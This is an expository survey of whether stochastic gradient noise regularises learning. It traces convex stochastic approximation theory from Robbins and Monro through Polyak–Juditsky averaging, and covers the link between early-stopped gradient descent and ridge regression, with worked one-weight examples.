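# SGD noise as a regulariser: what convex optimisation theory established and how far it applies to deep learning

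## What SGD noise is and what it would mean for it to regularise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits a model to data by adjusting numbers in the model called weights. A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example. SGD repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on one example, or on a small random batch of examples. The method descends from a 1951 paper by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, and SGD or a close relative trains most neural networks today.

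Each SGD step uses only a few examples, which saves computing time but makes the step's direction partly random. Many researchers think this noise also keeps models with very many weights away from solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data, a belief described in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019). Anything that has this effect is a regulariser, and statisticians usually use an explicit penalty on large weights. Whether SGD noise is a regulariser matters for neural networks because they often have enough weights to fit every training example exactly, so a low training loss cannot by itself explain why they work on new data. It also matters in practice because spreading training over many machines tends to mean larger batches and less noise, and engineers need to know whether this reduces accuracy.

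### The update, the risks and the shapes of losses

Let w be the weights, z an example and f(w; z) the loss on that example. The population risk is the expected loss on a new example, F(w) = E[f(w; z)]. The empirical risk is the average loss on the n training examples, F_S(w) = (1/n) Σ f(w; z_i). The goal is to make F small, but computing F requires knowing the distribution that produces the examples, so in practice people minimise F_S (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2018, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*). Any model that minimises F_S is an empirical risk minimiser, or ERM. A model's excess risk is its population risk minus the smallest population risk that any setting of the weights achieves.

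Full-batch gradient descent (GD) uses the whole training set at every step:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇F_S(w_t)

Here η is the step size and ∇ denotes the gradient. SGD replaces ∇F_S(w_t) with g_t, the average gradient over a random batch of B examples. The gradient noise is the error in that replacement, ξ_t = g_t − ∇F_S(w_t), and so the SGD update is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇F_S(w_t) − η ξ_t

*Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) analyses SGD as gradient descent plus a disturbance whose average, given everything that happened before step t, is zero.

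Theorems about SGD depend heavily on the shape of the loss. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, give the standard definitions, in which x and y are any two settings of the weights:

- A convex loss satisfies f(tx + (1−t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1−t) f(y) for every t between 0 and 1. A straight line joining two points on the graph never passes below it, so wherever the gradient is zero the loss is at its global minimum.
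- A μ-strongly convex loss rises at least as fast as a parabola: f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖², with μ > 0. It has exactly one minimiser.
- An L-smooth loss has a gradient that changes at a limited rate, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.
- A G-Lipschitz loss has bounded slope, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ G‖x − y‖.

With a single weight, the squared loss ½(w−y)² is convex, smooth and strongly convex, but its slope grows without limit, so it is Lipschitz only on a bounded range. The absolute loss |w−y| is Lipschitz everywhere because its slope never exceeds 1, but it isn't smooth because it has a kink at y. With many weights, the squared loss of a linear model is still convex, but it stops being strongly convex once the weights outnumber the examples, because some changes to the weights then leave every training prediction unchanged. The average loss can also be convex when the losses on individual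 examples are not. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, require convexity only of the population risk, a weaker condition than most of the literature imposes.

The noise in a batch of B examples is the average of B independent single-example errors, each with mean zero and variance σ². The variances of independent errors add, so the sum has variance Bσ². Averaging divides the sum by B and its variance by B², which leaves σ²/B. The typical size of the noise therefore falls as 1/√B, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

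The amount of noise also depends on the step size η. Each step adds about η²σ²/B to the variance of the weights, and covering a given distance takes on the order of 1/η steps, so the accumulated variance is roughly ησ²/B. Experimenters therefore often treat the ratio η/B as the strength of the noise.

The 1/B rule assumes that the same example can appear twice in a batch. For batches without repeats, Garrigos and Gower give the variance at a minimiser as (n−B)/(B(n−1)) times the single-example variance. With small batches the difference hardly matters. When the batch is half the training set, the variance is about half what the 1/B rule predicts, and at B = n it is zero because SGD is then the same as GD.

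### A two-target example

Suppose a model has one weight w, the loss is ½(w−y)², and the training set has two targets, 0 and 2. The gradient is w on the first example and w−2 on the second. The full gradient is their average, w−1, so the empirical risk is lowest at w = 1. The noise is the single-example gradient minus the full gradient, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance at every w.

Suppose η = 0.1. From w = 5, GD moves to 4.6, while SGD moves to 4.5 or 4.7 depending on which example it draws. All of these steps reduce the training loss. From w = 1, GD does not move, while SGD moves to 0.9 or 1.1, which raises the training loss from 0.5 to 0.505. Bottou and colleagues describe a similar example, due to Dimitri Bertsekas, and call the area around the minimum a region of confusion. Here it is the interval between 0 and 2, where the two examples' gradients have opposite signs. The noise is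 the same size inside this interval as outside it, but the full gradient is smaller.

With a batch of two drawn with replacement, the noise is +1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is ½, in line with the 1/B rule. Without replacement, a batch of two is the whole training set and there is no noise.

### Fresh samples and a fixed training set

Suppose the two targets in the example were drawn from a wider population in which the target is 2 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The best weight for the population is its average, 1.4. The training set {0, 2} has average 1.

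SGD can now either draw a fresh example from the population at each step or keep resampling the two it has. Weissmann writes these as separate algorithms, though the arithmetic of a step is identical. With fresh samples, the noise is the difference between one example's gradient and the population gradient, which is +1.4 or −0.6, and SGD fluctuates around 1.4. With resampling, the noise is ±1 and SGD fluctuates around 1. The gap between 1 and 1.4 comes from the training set. It is the same at every step, so it isn't gradient noise and taking more steps doesn't average it out.

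One-pass SGD uses each training example once, so every example is fresh. Multi-pass SGD reuses the examples, and from the second pass on it is fitting that particular training set. Bottou and colleagues make the same point about drawing examples without replacement, where one can treat the method as minimising either the expected or the empirical risk, but only until the training set runs out.

Multi-pass SGD can be compared directly with its noiseless counterpart, GD on the training set, but the noiseless counterpart of one-pass SGD is GD on the population risk, which cannot be run in practice. Comparing one-pass SGD with GD on the training set changes both the noise and the objective, so either could explain a better result for SGD.

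Resampling noise can also vanish. Garrigos and Gower say that interpolation holds when one setting of the weights minimises the loss on every example. If the two-target model has a second weight v that adds to the prediction only for the example with target 2, then w = 0 and v = 2 fit both targets exactly. Both gradients are zero at that point, so the noise is zero too.

### Overfitting and ridge regression

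A model can fit its training data too closely. Bottou and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that memorises the label of each training example and answers arbitrarily on everything else, so it has no training error but is useless on new data. In milder cases of overfitting, a lower empirical risk comes with a higher population risk.

Statisticians split the error of a trained model into bias and variance, which are defined by training on many datasets of the same size. The bias is the distance between the average trained weight and the best weight, and the variance is the mean squared distance of the trained weights from their average. For one weight w and the loss ½(w−y)², the expected excess risk is ½(bias² + variance).

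For training sets of two examples from the two-target population, the ERM is the average of the two sampled targets. Its bias is zero and its variance is 0.42, giving an expected excess risk of 0.21. Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970, adds λw² to the sum of squared errors, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution becomes the sum of the sampled targets divided by 2+λ, so every estimate shrinks towards zero, which adds bias and reduces variance. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) treats this trade-off as central to choosing λ. At λ = 0.43, the best value here, the expected excess risk falls to 0.17. At λ = 2 it rises to 0.30, which is worse than with no penalty.

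For a linear model with data matrix X and true weights θ, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the bias of ridge regression as [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX − I]θ. The bias grows with λ while the variance shrinks. The best λ depends on the unknown θ, so practitioners usually pick it by cross-validation, training on part of the data and scoring on the rest. The penalty also makes any convex loss strongly convex, as Garrigos and Gower show, so the penalised loss has a single minimiser even when weights outnumber examples.

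Two SGD runs on the same data end at different weights, so SGD noise adds to the variance that already comes from the choice of training set. To act as a regulariser, the noise has to reduce the rest of the error by more than the variance it adds.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that SGD reaches a low excess risk without a regulariser in the objective can be true even if the noise contributes nothing. Small steps, a limited number of steps, averaging the points SGD visited, or fresh data could each be responsible. Showing that the noise is responsible requires comparing SGD with GD using the same data, starting point, step size, number of steps and averaging.

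Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* for least squares with many weights, using gradient flow (GD in the limit of tiny steps) as the noiseless method. They proved that the noise only raises the population risk. The two-target example shows why. The gradient is linear in w, so the average position of SGD after any number of steps is exactly GD's position, and because the risk is convex, the average risk over SGD's possible positions is at least the risk at their average. The argument needs the gradient to be linear, and Paquette and colleagues say their result does not rule out benefits in non-convex problems.

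A stronger claim is that SGD's output solves a penalised problem, meaning that the weights SGD returns minimise F_S(w) + R(w), exactly or nearly, for some penalty R. Kale and colleagues treat this as the idea behind "implicit regularisation", a preference for some solutions that comes from the algorithm rather than the objective. They also point out that R must not depend freely on the training data. Otherwise, for any algorithm, one could write down a penalty with its minimum at whatever the algorithm returned.

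The test here compares SGD with regularised ERM, for which ridge is the natural choice in linear regression. *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares averaged SGD with ridge problem by problem. Matching ridge's risk is limited evidence that SGD noise regularises, because two methods can have the same excess risk at quite different weights, and GD stopped early also behaves much like ridge without any noise.

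Another claim is that noise affects which of several minimisers SGD reaches. This cannot apply to a strongly convex loss, which has only one minimiser. When there are many, the relevant comparison is between the minimiser SGD reaches and the other ERMs, especially the one GD reaches from the same starting point.

A small change to the two-target example shows such an effect. If the prediction is a product of two weights, uv, then every pair with uv = 1 minimises the training loss. GD settles at whichever pair it reaches, because the full gradient is zero there. SGD keeps moving, and each single-example step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv−y)², which is about 1 − η² near the minimum. Over many steps, u and v therefore drift towards equal size, where the loss surface curves least. If the prediction is instead the sum u + v, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so u − v keeps its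 starting value and the noise does not favour any minimiser.

Even in the product model, the drift does not improve predictions on new data, since all pairs with uv = 1 make the same prediction. For noise to regularise, it must favour some minimisers, and those must have lower population risk than the others. *Shape Matters* (2020) reports an experiment in which both conditions seem to hold. SGD with ordinary batch noise, or with label noise (random changes to the training targets, drawn afresh at each step), generalised from arbitrary starting points without a regularisation penalty. GD did not, and neither did SGD with Gaussian noise, so the form of the noise mattered as well as its presence.

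## Converging despite noise and matching the best fit in one pass, 1951 to 1992

The first theory of noisy steps came from statisticians who regarded the noise as measurement error. A typical problem was to find the dose of a drug at which 30 per cent of animals respond. The experimenter picks a dose x and sees only whether one animal responds (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The average response M(x) rises with the dose, but nobody knows its formula. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, proposed to correct the dose after every animal:

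x_{t+1} = x_t + η_t(α − Y_t)

Here α is the target response rate, 0.3. After a response, the next dose falls by 0.7η_t; otherwise it rises by 0.3η_t. At the right dose, responses occur 30 per cent of the time, so the two corrections cancel on average.

A convex risk is lowest where its gradient is zero, so replacing M with the gradient of the population risk and α with zero gives SGD. According to *Stochastic Approximation* (Lai and Yuan, 2021), Monro originally wanted to find the maximum or minimum of an unknown function. In 1952, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published a method for that problem that estimates the slope from two noisy measurements of the function. Each observation in all this work is new, so the results are about one-pass SGD, and the goal is w*, the weight with the lowest population risk.

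### Why the steps must shrink, but not too fast

Robbins and Monro's theorem requires that the step sizes have an infinite sum, Σ η_t = ∞, and that their squares have a finite sum, Σ η_t² < ∞. Steps of 1/t meet both conditions.

SGD can stall before it reaches w* if its step sizes have a finite sum. Suppose the loss is ½(w−y)² and the step sizes are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …. Each step multiplies the average of w − w* by 1 − η_t, and the product (3/4)(8/9)(15/16)… is ½. A run that starts 3.6 away from w* therefore stays more than 1.8 away on average, however many examples it sees.

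The condition on the squares limits the noise, since each step adds variance in proportion to η_t². When the squares have a finite sum, the total variance added after step T shrinks to zero as T grows. Lai and Yuan show why the steps need to shrink, using the example of Newton's method, which divides each gradient by the curvature. If the gradients are noisy, the latest error enters each new weight without being scaled down over time, so the weights cannot converge unless the errors vanish. Constant steps have the same problem.

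The convergence proof follows one number, the expected squared distance D_t = E(w_t − w*)². Expanding the square in the SGD update gives

D_{t+1} = D_t − 2η_t E[(w_t − w*)F′(w_t)] + η_t² E[g_t²]

The middle term contains the true slope F′ and no noise, because the noise averages to zero at every w_t. For a convex risk, this term never increases the distance. The last term is the average squared gradient, which equals the squared true slope plus the noise variance. So the average squared distance to w* is larger after a noisy step than after a noiseless step from the same point with the same step size.

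Robbins and Monro assumed that observations stay within fixed limits, so E[g_t²] never exceeds some constant G². The increases therefore sum to at most G² Σ η_t², which is finite. Since D_t cannot go below zero, the reductions must also have a finite sum, so D_t converges.

Suppose that limit were a positive number δ. If the risk is μ-strongly convex, the reduction at step t is at least 2μη_t D_t, which would eventually be about 2μδη_t. Because Σ η_t is infinite, the reductions would have an infinite sum, which contradicts the previous step of the proof. The limit is therefore zero.

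Robbins and Monro did not assume strong convexity. A response probability levels off at 1, so when the dose is far from the right one, the average correction is small compared with the remaining distance. They therefore bounded the distance from the right dose at step t by the initial distance plus a constant times η_1 + … + η_{t−1}. The proof then works if the sum of η_t/(η_1 + … + η_{t−1}) is infinite, which is equivalent to Σ η_t = ∞. Their theorem gives convergence in mean square. According to Lai and Yuan, Julius Blum proved in 1954, under weaker conditions, that the sequence also converges with probability one.

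### The running mean

Convergence alone does not tell us how SGD compares with the ERM for the same examples. For the loss ½(w−y)² with step 1/t, the answer is an exact tie:

w_{t+1} = w_t − (1/t)(w_t − y_t) = ((t−1)w_t + y_t)/t

If w_t is the mean of the first t−1 targets, then w_{t+1} is the mean of the first t. The first step has size 1, so it lands on y_1 whatever the starting point. For example, starting from w = 5 with targets 2, 0, 2 and 2, SGD moves to 2, 1, 1.33 and finally 1.5, which is the sample mean.

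The sample mean is also the ERM for this loss, and GD on the same four targets would converge to it. One pass of SGD therefore reaches the same weight as a full fit, whatever the data, without storing any examples. The noise does not improve the answer. If the targets come from the earlier population, which gives 2 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, both methods have an expected squared error of 0.84/n after n examples.

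### The limit law for steps of a/t

For other losses the tie holds only in the limit, and only for the right step size. Chung (1954), in *On a Stochastic Approximation Method*, proved that the error of the Robbins–Monro method, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution. Let H be the curvature of the population risk at w*, meaning its second derivative, and let V be the variance of a single-example gradient there. With steps of a/t, √t(w_t − w*) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

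a²V/(2aH − 1), provided that 2aH > 1.

A short calculation recovers the formula. Near w* the slope is about H(w − w*), so a step multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − 2aH/t and adds a²V/t². Suppose D_t is about C/t for some constant C. Since C/t falls by about C/t² in one step, C must satisfy 2aHC − a²V = C, which gives C = a²V/(2aH − 1).

With s = aH, the variance is (V/H²) · s²/(2s − 1). Since s² − (2s − 1) = (s − 1)², the fraction is never below 1, and it equals 1 only at s = 1. The best choice is therefore a = 1/H, which gives variance V/H².

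The ERM has the same variance. The ERM ŵ makes the average gradient over the n examples zero. Near w*, that gradient is about H(ŵ − w*) plus the average of the n single-example gradients at w*. The error ŵ − w* is therefore about minus the average gradient at w* divided by H, so √n times the error has variance V/H². Both methods have an excess risk of about V/(2Hn).

The formula also gives the increase in variance from guessing the curvature wrongly, which Hodges and Lehmann (1956) tabulated in *Two Approximations to the Robbins-Monro Process*. A step twice the best size multiplies the variance by 1.33, and a step either three times or 0.6 times the best size multiplies it by 1.8. At half the best size the formula breaks down, and below that the starting error dominates and shrinks very slowly. At a fifth of the best size, the squared starting error falls as t^(−0.4), so cutting it tenfold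 takes about 316 times as many examples. Hodges and Lehmann therefore preferred a step that might be too large to one that might be too small.

They also extended Chung's result to responses that level off, as in the dose problem. Chung's version had excluded such responses, although they were the main application at the time.

Batching does not change this limit. Robbins and Monro had already suggested taking r observations at the same dose and correcting by their average. This divides the noise variance by r but leaves only n/r steps for n examples. The two changes cancel, so the error after n examples has variance a²V/((2aH − 1)n) for every r. For a smooth one-dimensional problem with these steps, reducing the noise in each step by batching therefore has no lasting effect on accuracy for a given number of examples.

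### Efficient recursive methods in the 1970s

With many weights, H becomes a matrix and the curvature differs between directions, so no single a suits them all. If the curvature is 1 in one direction and 100 in another, a = 1 is best in the first, but in the second it gives s = 100 and a variance about 50 times the ERM's. With a = 1/100, the starting error in the first direction would hardly shrink, fading only as t^(−0.02).

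The remedy is a matrix of step sizes, H⁻¹/t, which gives a noisy form of Newton's method. The error then has limiting covariance H⁻¹VH⁻¹, where V is now the covariance matrix of the gradients. No other step matrix gives a smaller variance in any direction, according to *The case for and against fixed step-size* (2023).

During the 1970s statisticians worked out when a recursive method like this is as accurate as a full fit. They called an estimator asymptotically efficient if its limiting variance is the lowest that the statistical model allows, apart from exceptional cases. When a correct model is fitted by maximum likelihood, the loss is the negative log-probability of an example, and H and V both equal the Fisher information, which measures how much one example reveals about the weight. V/H² is then one over the Fisher information, which is the lowest attainable variance. Fabian (1978),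 in *On Asymptotically Efficient Recursive Estimation*, credits David Sakrison with the first proof that a stochastic approximation method can reach this variance, and Nevel'son and Has'minskij with further results.

Fabian's own contribution dealt with likelihoods that have several local minima, where a recursive method can settle at the wrong one. His modified procedure guides the sequence to the proper minimum using a separate estimate that converges to the true weight. It requires conditions close to, or weaker than, those for correcting a rough estimate with one step towards the maximum likelihood fit.

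Fabian (1973), in *Asymptotically Efficient Stochastic Approximation; The RM Case*, had asked whether the plain Robbins–Monro correction wastes information when measurement errors are not normally distributed. Dan Anbar and Sami Abdelhamid had independently shown in 1971 that an experimenter who knows the distribution of the errors can transform the observations to get an efficient method. Fabian achieved the same accuracy without knowing the distribution.

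For example, if the errors have density ½e^(−|x|), their variance is 2, and the transformation keeps only the sign of each error. This halves the limiting variance, from 2/H² to 1/H², by reducing the influence of large errors. A full maximum likelihood fit for the same distribution achieves the same reduction, so the recursive method matches the best fit but does not beat it.

Bottou and LeCun (2005), in *On-line Learning for Very Large Datasets*, later gave a reason to expect one pass of SGD to match the ERM. They treated the sequence of ERMs, refitted as each example arrives, as a random process. At the ERM for t examples, the average gradient over those examples is zero, so only the new example moves the fit. It moves the fit by roughly one Newton step of size 1/(t+1) on its own gradient. The matrix version of SGD takes almost the same step, so it is nearly the same process as refitting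 from scratch after every example. Bottou and LeCun concluded that when examples are plentiful, the main limit on learning is the informative examples not yet seen, rather than a failure to extract everything from those already used.

### Averaging instead of knowing the curvature

All these methods need H or an estimate of it. Around 1980, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed that they could estimate a single unknown slope as the procedure ran, using truncated least squares, and get the same limiting variance as if they had known the slope. With d weights, H has d² entries, and multivariate versions of their method either took extra measurements at each step or needed more computation.

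In 1992, Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky published a simpler solution, which David Ruppert had reached independently. It uses longer steps, such as t^(−2/3), and returns the average of all the points SGD visited. Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, states that √t times the error of the average approaches a normal distribution with the optimal covariance. In one dimension, that means variance V/H², although the method never uses H.

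The reason is visible when the risk is a parabola with curvature H. Rearranging the SGD update gives

w_t − w* = (w_t − w_{t+1})/(η_t H) − ξ_t/H

where ξ_t is the gradient noise. Now average both sides over T steps. The noise part becomes the average of T independent errors divided by H, with variance V/(H²T), which is exactly what the ERM achieves. The other part consists of successive moves, which mostly cancel.

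With steps t^(−α), the remainder of the moves is about T^(α/2−1), which is smaller than the noise part when α is below 1. If the risk is not a parabola, its changing curvature adds an error of about T^(−α), which is smaller than the noise part when α is above ½. Polyak and Juditsky's theorem therefore covers steps that shrink more slowly than 1/t and faster than 1/√t.

In the two-direction example, one step-size rule now gives the best variance in both directions. Dippon and Renz (1997), in *Weighted Means in Stochastic Approximation of Minima*, found a similar benefit for Kiefer–Wolfowitz-type methods. Their weighted averages have the same limiting error as a Newton-type method, and they don't require knowing in advance how small the smallest curvature might be.

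The average is more accurate than the individual points that produce it. With H = 1 and steps of t^(−2/3), the squared errors of the individual points add up to about 150V over a million observations, against about 14V for steps of 1/t. Lai and Yuan make this point in general, and it matters if each point is a dose given to a patient. In machine learning only the final model counts, so the larger errors along the way do no harm.

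However, the average includes early points that may be far from w*. Lakshmanan lists averaging only the most recent points as the usual fix. Averages with geometrically decaying weights differ because some of them act like a ridge penalty.

### Matching the best fit with a finite number of examples

Polyak and Juditsky's theorem is asymptotic, so it does not show how many examples SGD needs before it is close to the ERM. In *Competing with the Empirical Risk Minimizer in a Single Pass*, Frostig, Ge and colleagues (2014) measured a one-pass method by the ratio of its expected excess risk to that of the ERM. They wanted this ratio to approach 1 at an explicit rate on every problem in a broad class.

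Unlike plain averaged SGD, their method works in stages. Each stage begins by averaging the gradients of a large group of fresh examples at a fixed reference point. Each step after that draws one new example, computes its gradient at both the current weight and the reference point, and uses the difference to correct the stored average. When the two points are close, their gradients on the same example nearly agree, so most of the noise cancels. The next stage starts where this one ended and uses a larger group.

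For least squares, the leading term of the guarantee is (1 + 4/b)² times the ERM's rate, where b is the factor by which the groups grow. The effect of the starting point can shrink faster than any fixed power of n, the number of examples. For a correct linear model with d weights, the ERM's excess risk is close to d times the noise variance of the targets, divided by n.

The guarantee applies only with a great deal of data. Let κ be the largest curvature of a single-example loss divided by the smallest curvature of the population risk. With b = 3, the theorem requires at least 3¹⁶κ examples, about 43 million times κ, and the leading term is still 5.4 times the ERM's rate. Bringing it within 21 per cent of the ERM's rate takes b = 40 and about 4 × 10²⁵ times κ examples. Frostig and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants, and they describe the method as competitive once n is somewhat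 larger than a constant times κ. The theorem is good evidence that the match with the ERM holds at finite sample sizes, but weak evidence about how many examples it needs.

The argument requires the population risk to be strongly convex, because κ is infinite otherwise. Other theoretical work dropped that assumption to get guarantees that hold in any number of dimensions.

Everyone who worked on these problems treated noise as an error to remove, whether by shrinking the steps, averaging the points or cancelling it between gradients. The most they claimed for SGD was that it could match the best fit to all the data. Robbins and Monro claimed less, writing that "no claim is made" for the efficiency of their procedure.

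Frostig and colleagues note that biased estimators can still outperform the ERM. One example is the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks several estimates at once towards a fixed point. One-pass SGD can also outperform the ERM if its steps are too short to erase the influence of the starting point. Hodges and Lehmann noticed this in 1956, when their exact calculations for small samples favoured smaller steps than the asymptotic theory did, especially if the first guess was good.

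Short steps can do better than the sample mean on the two-target population, where the best weight is 1.4 and V is 0.84. After five examples, the sample mean has an expected squared error of 0.168. SGD that starts at w = 1 and takes steps of 0.2/t has an expected squared error of 0.092, of which 0.060 comes from the starting point and 0.032 from the noise. The same steps taken on the population risk, without noise, would have an error of 0.060. The improvement comes from short steps keeping the weight near a good starting guess, and the noise makes the improvement smaller. From a start at w = 0, the same short steps with noise give an error of 0.77, more than four times that of the sample mean.

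## Stopping early as a form of penalty, 1974 to 2025

Short steps help SGD when they keep the weights close to a good starting guess, and taking only a few steps has the same effect. Applied mathematicians worked out how this acts as a penalty, using a method that has no gradient noise. In 1951, the year of Robbins and Monro's paper, Louis Landweber published an iteration for recovering an unknown function f from measurements g = Kf, where K is an operation that smooths f. A typical case is recovering a sharp image from a blurred one. Each step corrects f using the part of the measurements that it does not yet explain:

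f_k = f_{k−1} + ηKᵀ(g − Kf_{k−1})

The correction is minus the gradient of ½‖g − Kf‖², multiplied by η, so Landweber's iteration is GD on the squared error.

Blurring nearly erases fine detail. Restoring it means dividing by very small numbers, which magnifies measurement errors, and these can overwhelm the picture if the iteration runs too long. Strand (1974), in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration*, analysed how the iteration responds to the singular functions of K, a set of patterns that K shrinks by different amounts without mixing them. Strand also replaced η with a fixed operator that the user can choose to control how quickly each pattern is recovered. According to the textbook *Rank-Deficient and Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, the number of iterations determines how much of each pattern appears in the result, so it works as a regularisation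 parameter.

### What gradient descent keeps after k steps

The same calculation applies to least squares with any linear model. The training loss is quadratic, and GD moves independently along each eigenvector of XᵀX/n, where X holds the training inputs. The curvature h along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue, which is large in directions where the inputs vary a lot.

Let ŵ be the least-squares weight in one direction. The gradient there is h(w − ŵ), so each GD step multiplies the remaining distance to ŵ by 1 − ηh. Starting from zero, GD reaches

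w_k = [1 − (1 − ηh)^k] ŵ

Ridge regression with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² added to the average loss gives [h/(h + λ)] ŵ. If ηh is at most 1, early-stopped gradient descent and ridge regression therefore both multiply ŵ by a spectral filter, which is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the curvature h.

When the curvature is small, the GD factor is about ηkh and the ridge factor is about h/λ. The two agree if λ = 1/(ηk), so more steps correspond to a weaker penalty. With η = 1 and k = 10, GD keeps 1.00 of the fit in a direction with curvature 1 and 0.096 of it in a direction with curvature 0.01. Ridge with λ = 0.1 keeps 0.91 in the first direction and 0.091 in the second.

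| Curvature h | GD, 10 steps | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | GD, 100 steps | Ridge, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Shrinking helps because the targets contain random errors. If these have variance v, ŵ has variance v/(nh). The full fit is therefore least reliable where the curvature is small, which is where both filters shrink it most. Suppose v/n = 0.01, the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, and the true weight is 0.5 in both directions. The expected squared distance between the full fit and the true weights is 1.01. Ten GD steps reduce it to 0.224, and ridge with λ = 0.1 reduces it to 0.225. Predictions improve less, because errors in low-curvature directions have little effect on them. If new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs, the expected excess risk falls from 0.010 to 0.006.

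The benefit of stopping early depends on the true weights. If the true weight in the flat direction were 2 instead of 0.5, ten GD steps would give an expected squared distance of 3.29, more than three times that of the full fit.

All the noise in this example is in the targets. Gradient descent has no gradient noise, yet stopping it early has almost the same effect as a ridge penalty.

### How close early stopping comes to ridge

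By 1989, Nelson Morgan and Hervé Bourlard had found that early stopping worked well for training neural networks. In 2004, Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu were among the first to make its link with ridge regression explicit. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces this history and shows how close early stopping and ridge regression are.

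They first proved that GD stopped at step k solves a penalised least-squares problem exactly. In a direction with curvature h, the penalty is (q/2)w², with

q = h / [(1 − ηh)^(−k) − 1]

In flat directions q is about 1/(ηk), as for ridge, but it is smaller in steeper ones. With η = 1 and k = 10, q is 0.095 for a curvature of 0.01 and 0.054 for a curvature of 0.1. As training continues, q falls towards zero. The penalty depends on the training inputs, through h, but not on the targets.

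*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this result as a test case for a method of estimating hidden penalties. The estimation is difficult because the penalty on p weights is a symmetric matrix with p(p+1)/2 free entries, or 500,500 for a model with 1,000 weights.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani then compared the two methods' errors, using gradient flow so that the filter becomes 1 − e^(−ht), with t = ηk. With λ = 1/t, the ridge filter is ht/(1 + ht). Writing x for ht, two inequalities give the result:

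- e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x). The left side is the part of the true weight that gradient flow has not yet recovered, so its bias is never larger than ridge's.
- 1 − e^(−x) ≤ 1.2985 x/(1 + x). Variance depends on the square of the filter, so gradient flow's variance is at most 1.2985² = 1.6862 times ridge's.

Gradient flow's expected squared distance from the true weights is therefore at most 1.6862 times ridge's, at every stopping time and for any inputs and true weights. The bound does not limit how far gradient flow's error can fall below ridge's. The ratio between the two filters is largest at x = 1.79, where gradient flow keeps 0.83 of the fit and ridge keeps 0.64.

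Matching λ to 1/t does not give either method its best setting. When each is tuned to its best setting, and the true weights are equally large on average in every direction, the ratio of their errors lies between 1 and 1.2147. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio was 1.0036.

Ridge always does at least as well in that comparison, because it is the best possible method when the true weights come from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. Gradient flow is the best possible method when that variance is instead (v/n)(e^(ht) − 1)/h, which is larger in directions of high curvature. Which method does better therefore depends on whether the true weights are larger in the directions where the inputs vary most.

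### Adding gradient noise

The two-target example showed that SGD's average position matches GD's when the gradient is linear in w. The same holds for least squares with any number of weights. The full gradient is Hw − b, where H = XᵀX/n and b = Xᵀy/n. The batch gradient at step t is H_t w_t − b_t, where H_t and b_t are the same quantities computed on that batch. Over all possible batches, H_t and b_t average to H and b.

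SGD draws each batch independently of its current position, so the average of H_t w_t is H E[w_t]. Averaging the SGD update therefore gives

E[w_{t+1}] = E[w_t] − η(H E[w_t] − b)

This is the GD update applied to E[w_t], so if SGD and GD start at the same point, E[w_t] equals GD's position at every step. On average, SGD therefore applies the same spectral filter as GD.

The argument fails if the gradient is not linear in w. Suppose the loss is ¼w⁴, so that the gradient is w³, and SGD is equally likely to be at 0.9 or 1.1. Its average gradient is 1.03, but the gradient at its average position is 1, so its average position moves further than GD would from that point. The argument also requires independent batches. If SGD goes through the training set in shuffled order, the examples left in a pass depend on those already used, and the equality no longer holds exactly.

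For least squares, the excess risk is quadratic in the weights, so the expected excess risk of SGD equals that of GD plus a term for SGD's variance around the GD path. In the two-target example, GD starting at w = 0 with η = 0.1 reaches 0.651 after ten steps. The best weight is 1.4, so GD's excess risk is 0.280. SGD's weight has the same mean and a variance of 0.046, which raises the expected excess risk to 0.303.

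Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares*, extended the comparison with ridge to SGD. They modelled SGD as gradient flow plus a continuous random disturbance. When one simulates their equation in steps of size η, its mean and covariance match those of SGD at every step. Its bias is the same as that of gradient flow, and the random batches add to its variance. At λ = 1/t, they bound the error by the sum of three parts:

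- the squared bias of ridge;
- 1.6862 times the variance of ridge;
- a term for the batch noise, proportional to η/B.

The factor of 1.6862 comes from the earlier comparison between gradient flow and ridge, so it would be there even without gradient noise. The last term depends on how well the model fits the training data, since a batch gradient is a sum of inputs weighted by prediction errors. If the model can fit the training data exactly, the term disappears as training goes on. Otherwise part of it remains, because SGD with a constant step size keeps fluctuating around the least-squares solution.

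SGD noise depends on the prediction errors, and simpler models of the noise can lose this property. If every target is zero, SGD's noise shrinks along with the weights and SGD converges to zero, whereas a model with noise of fixed size keeps fluctuating.

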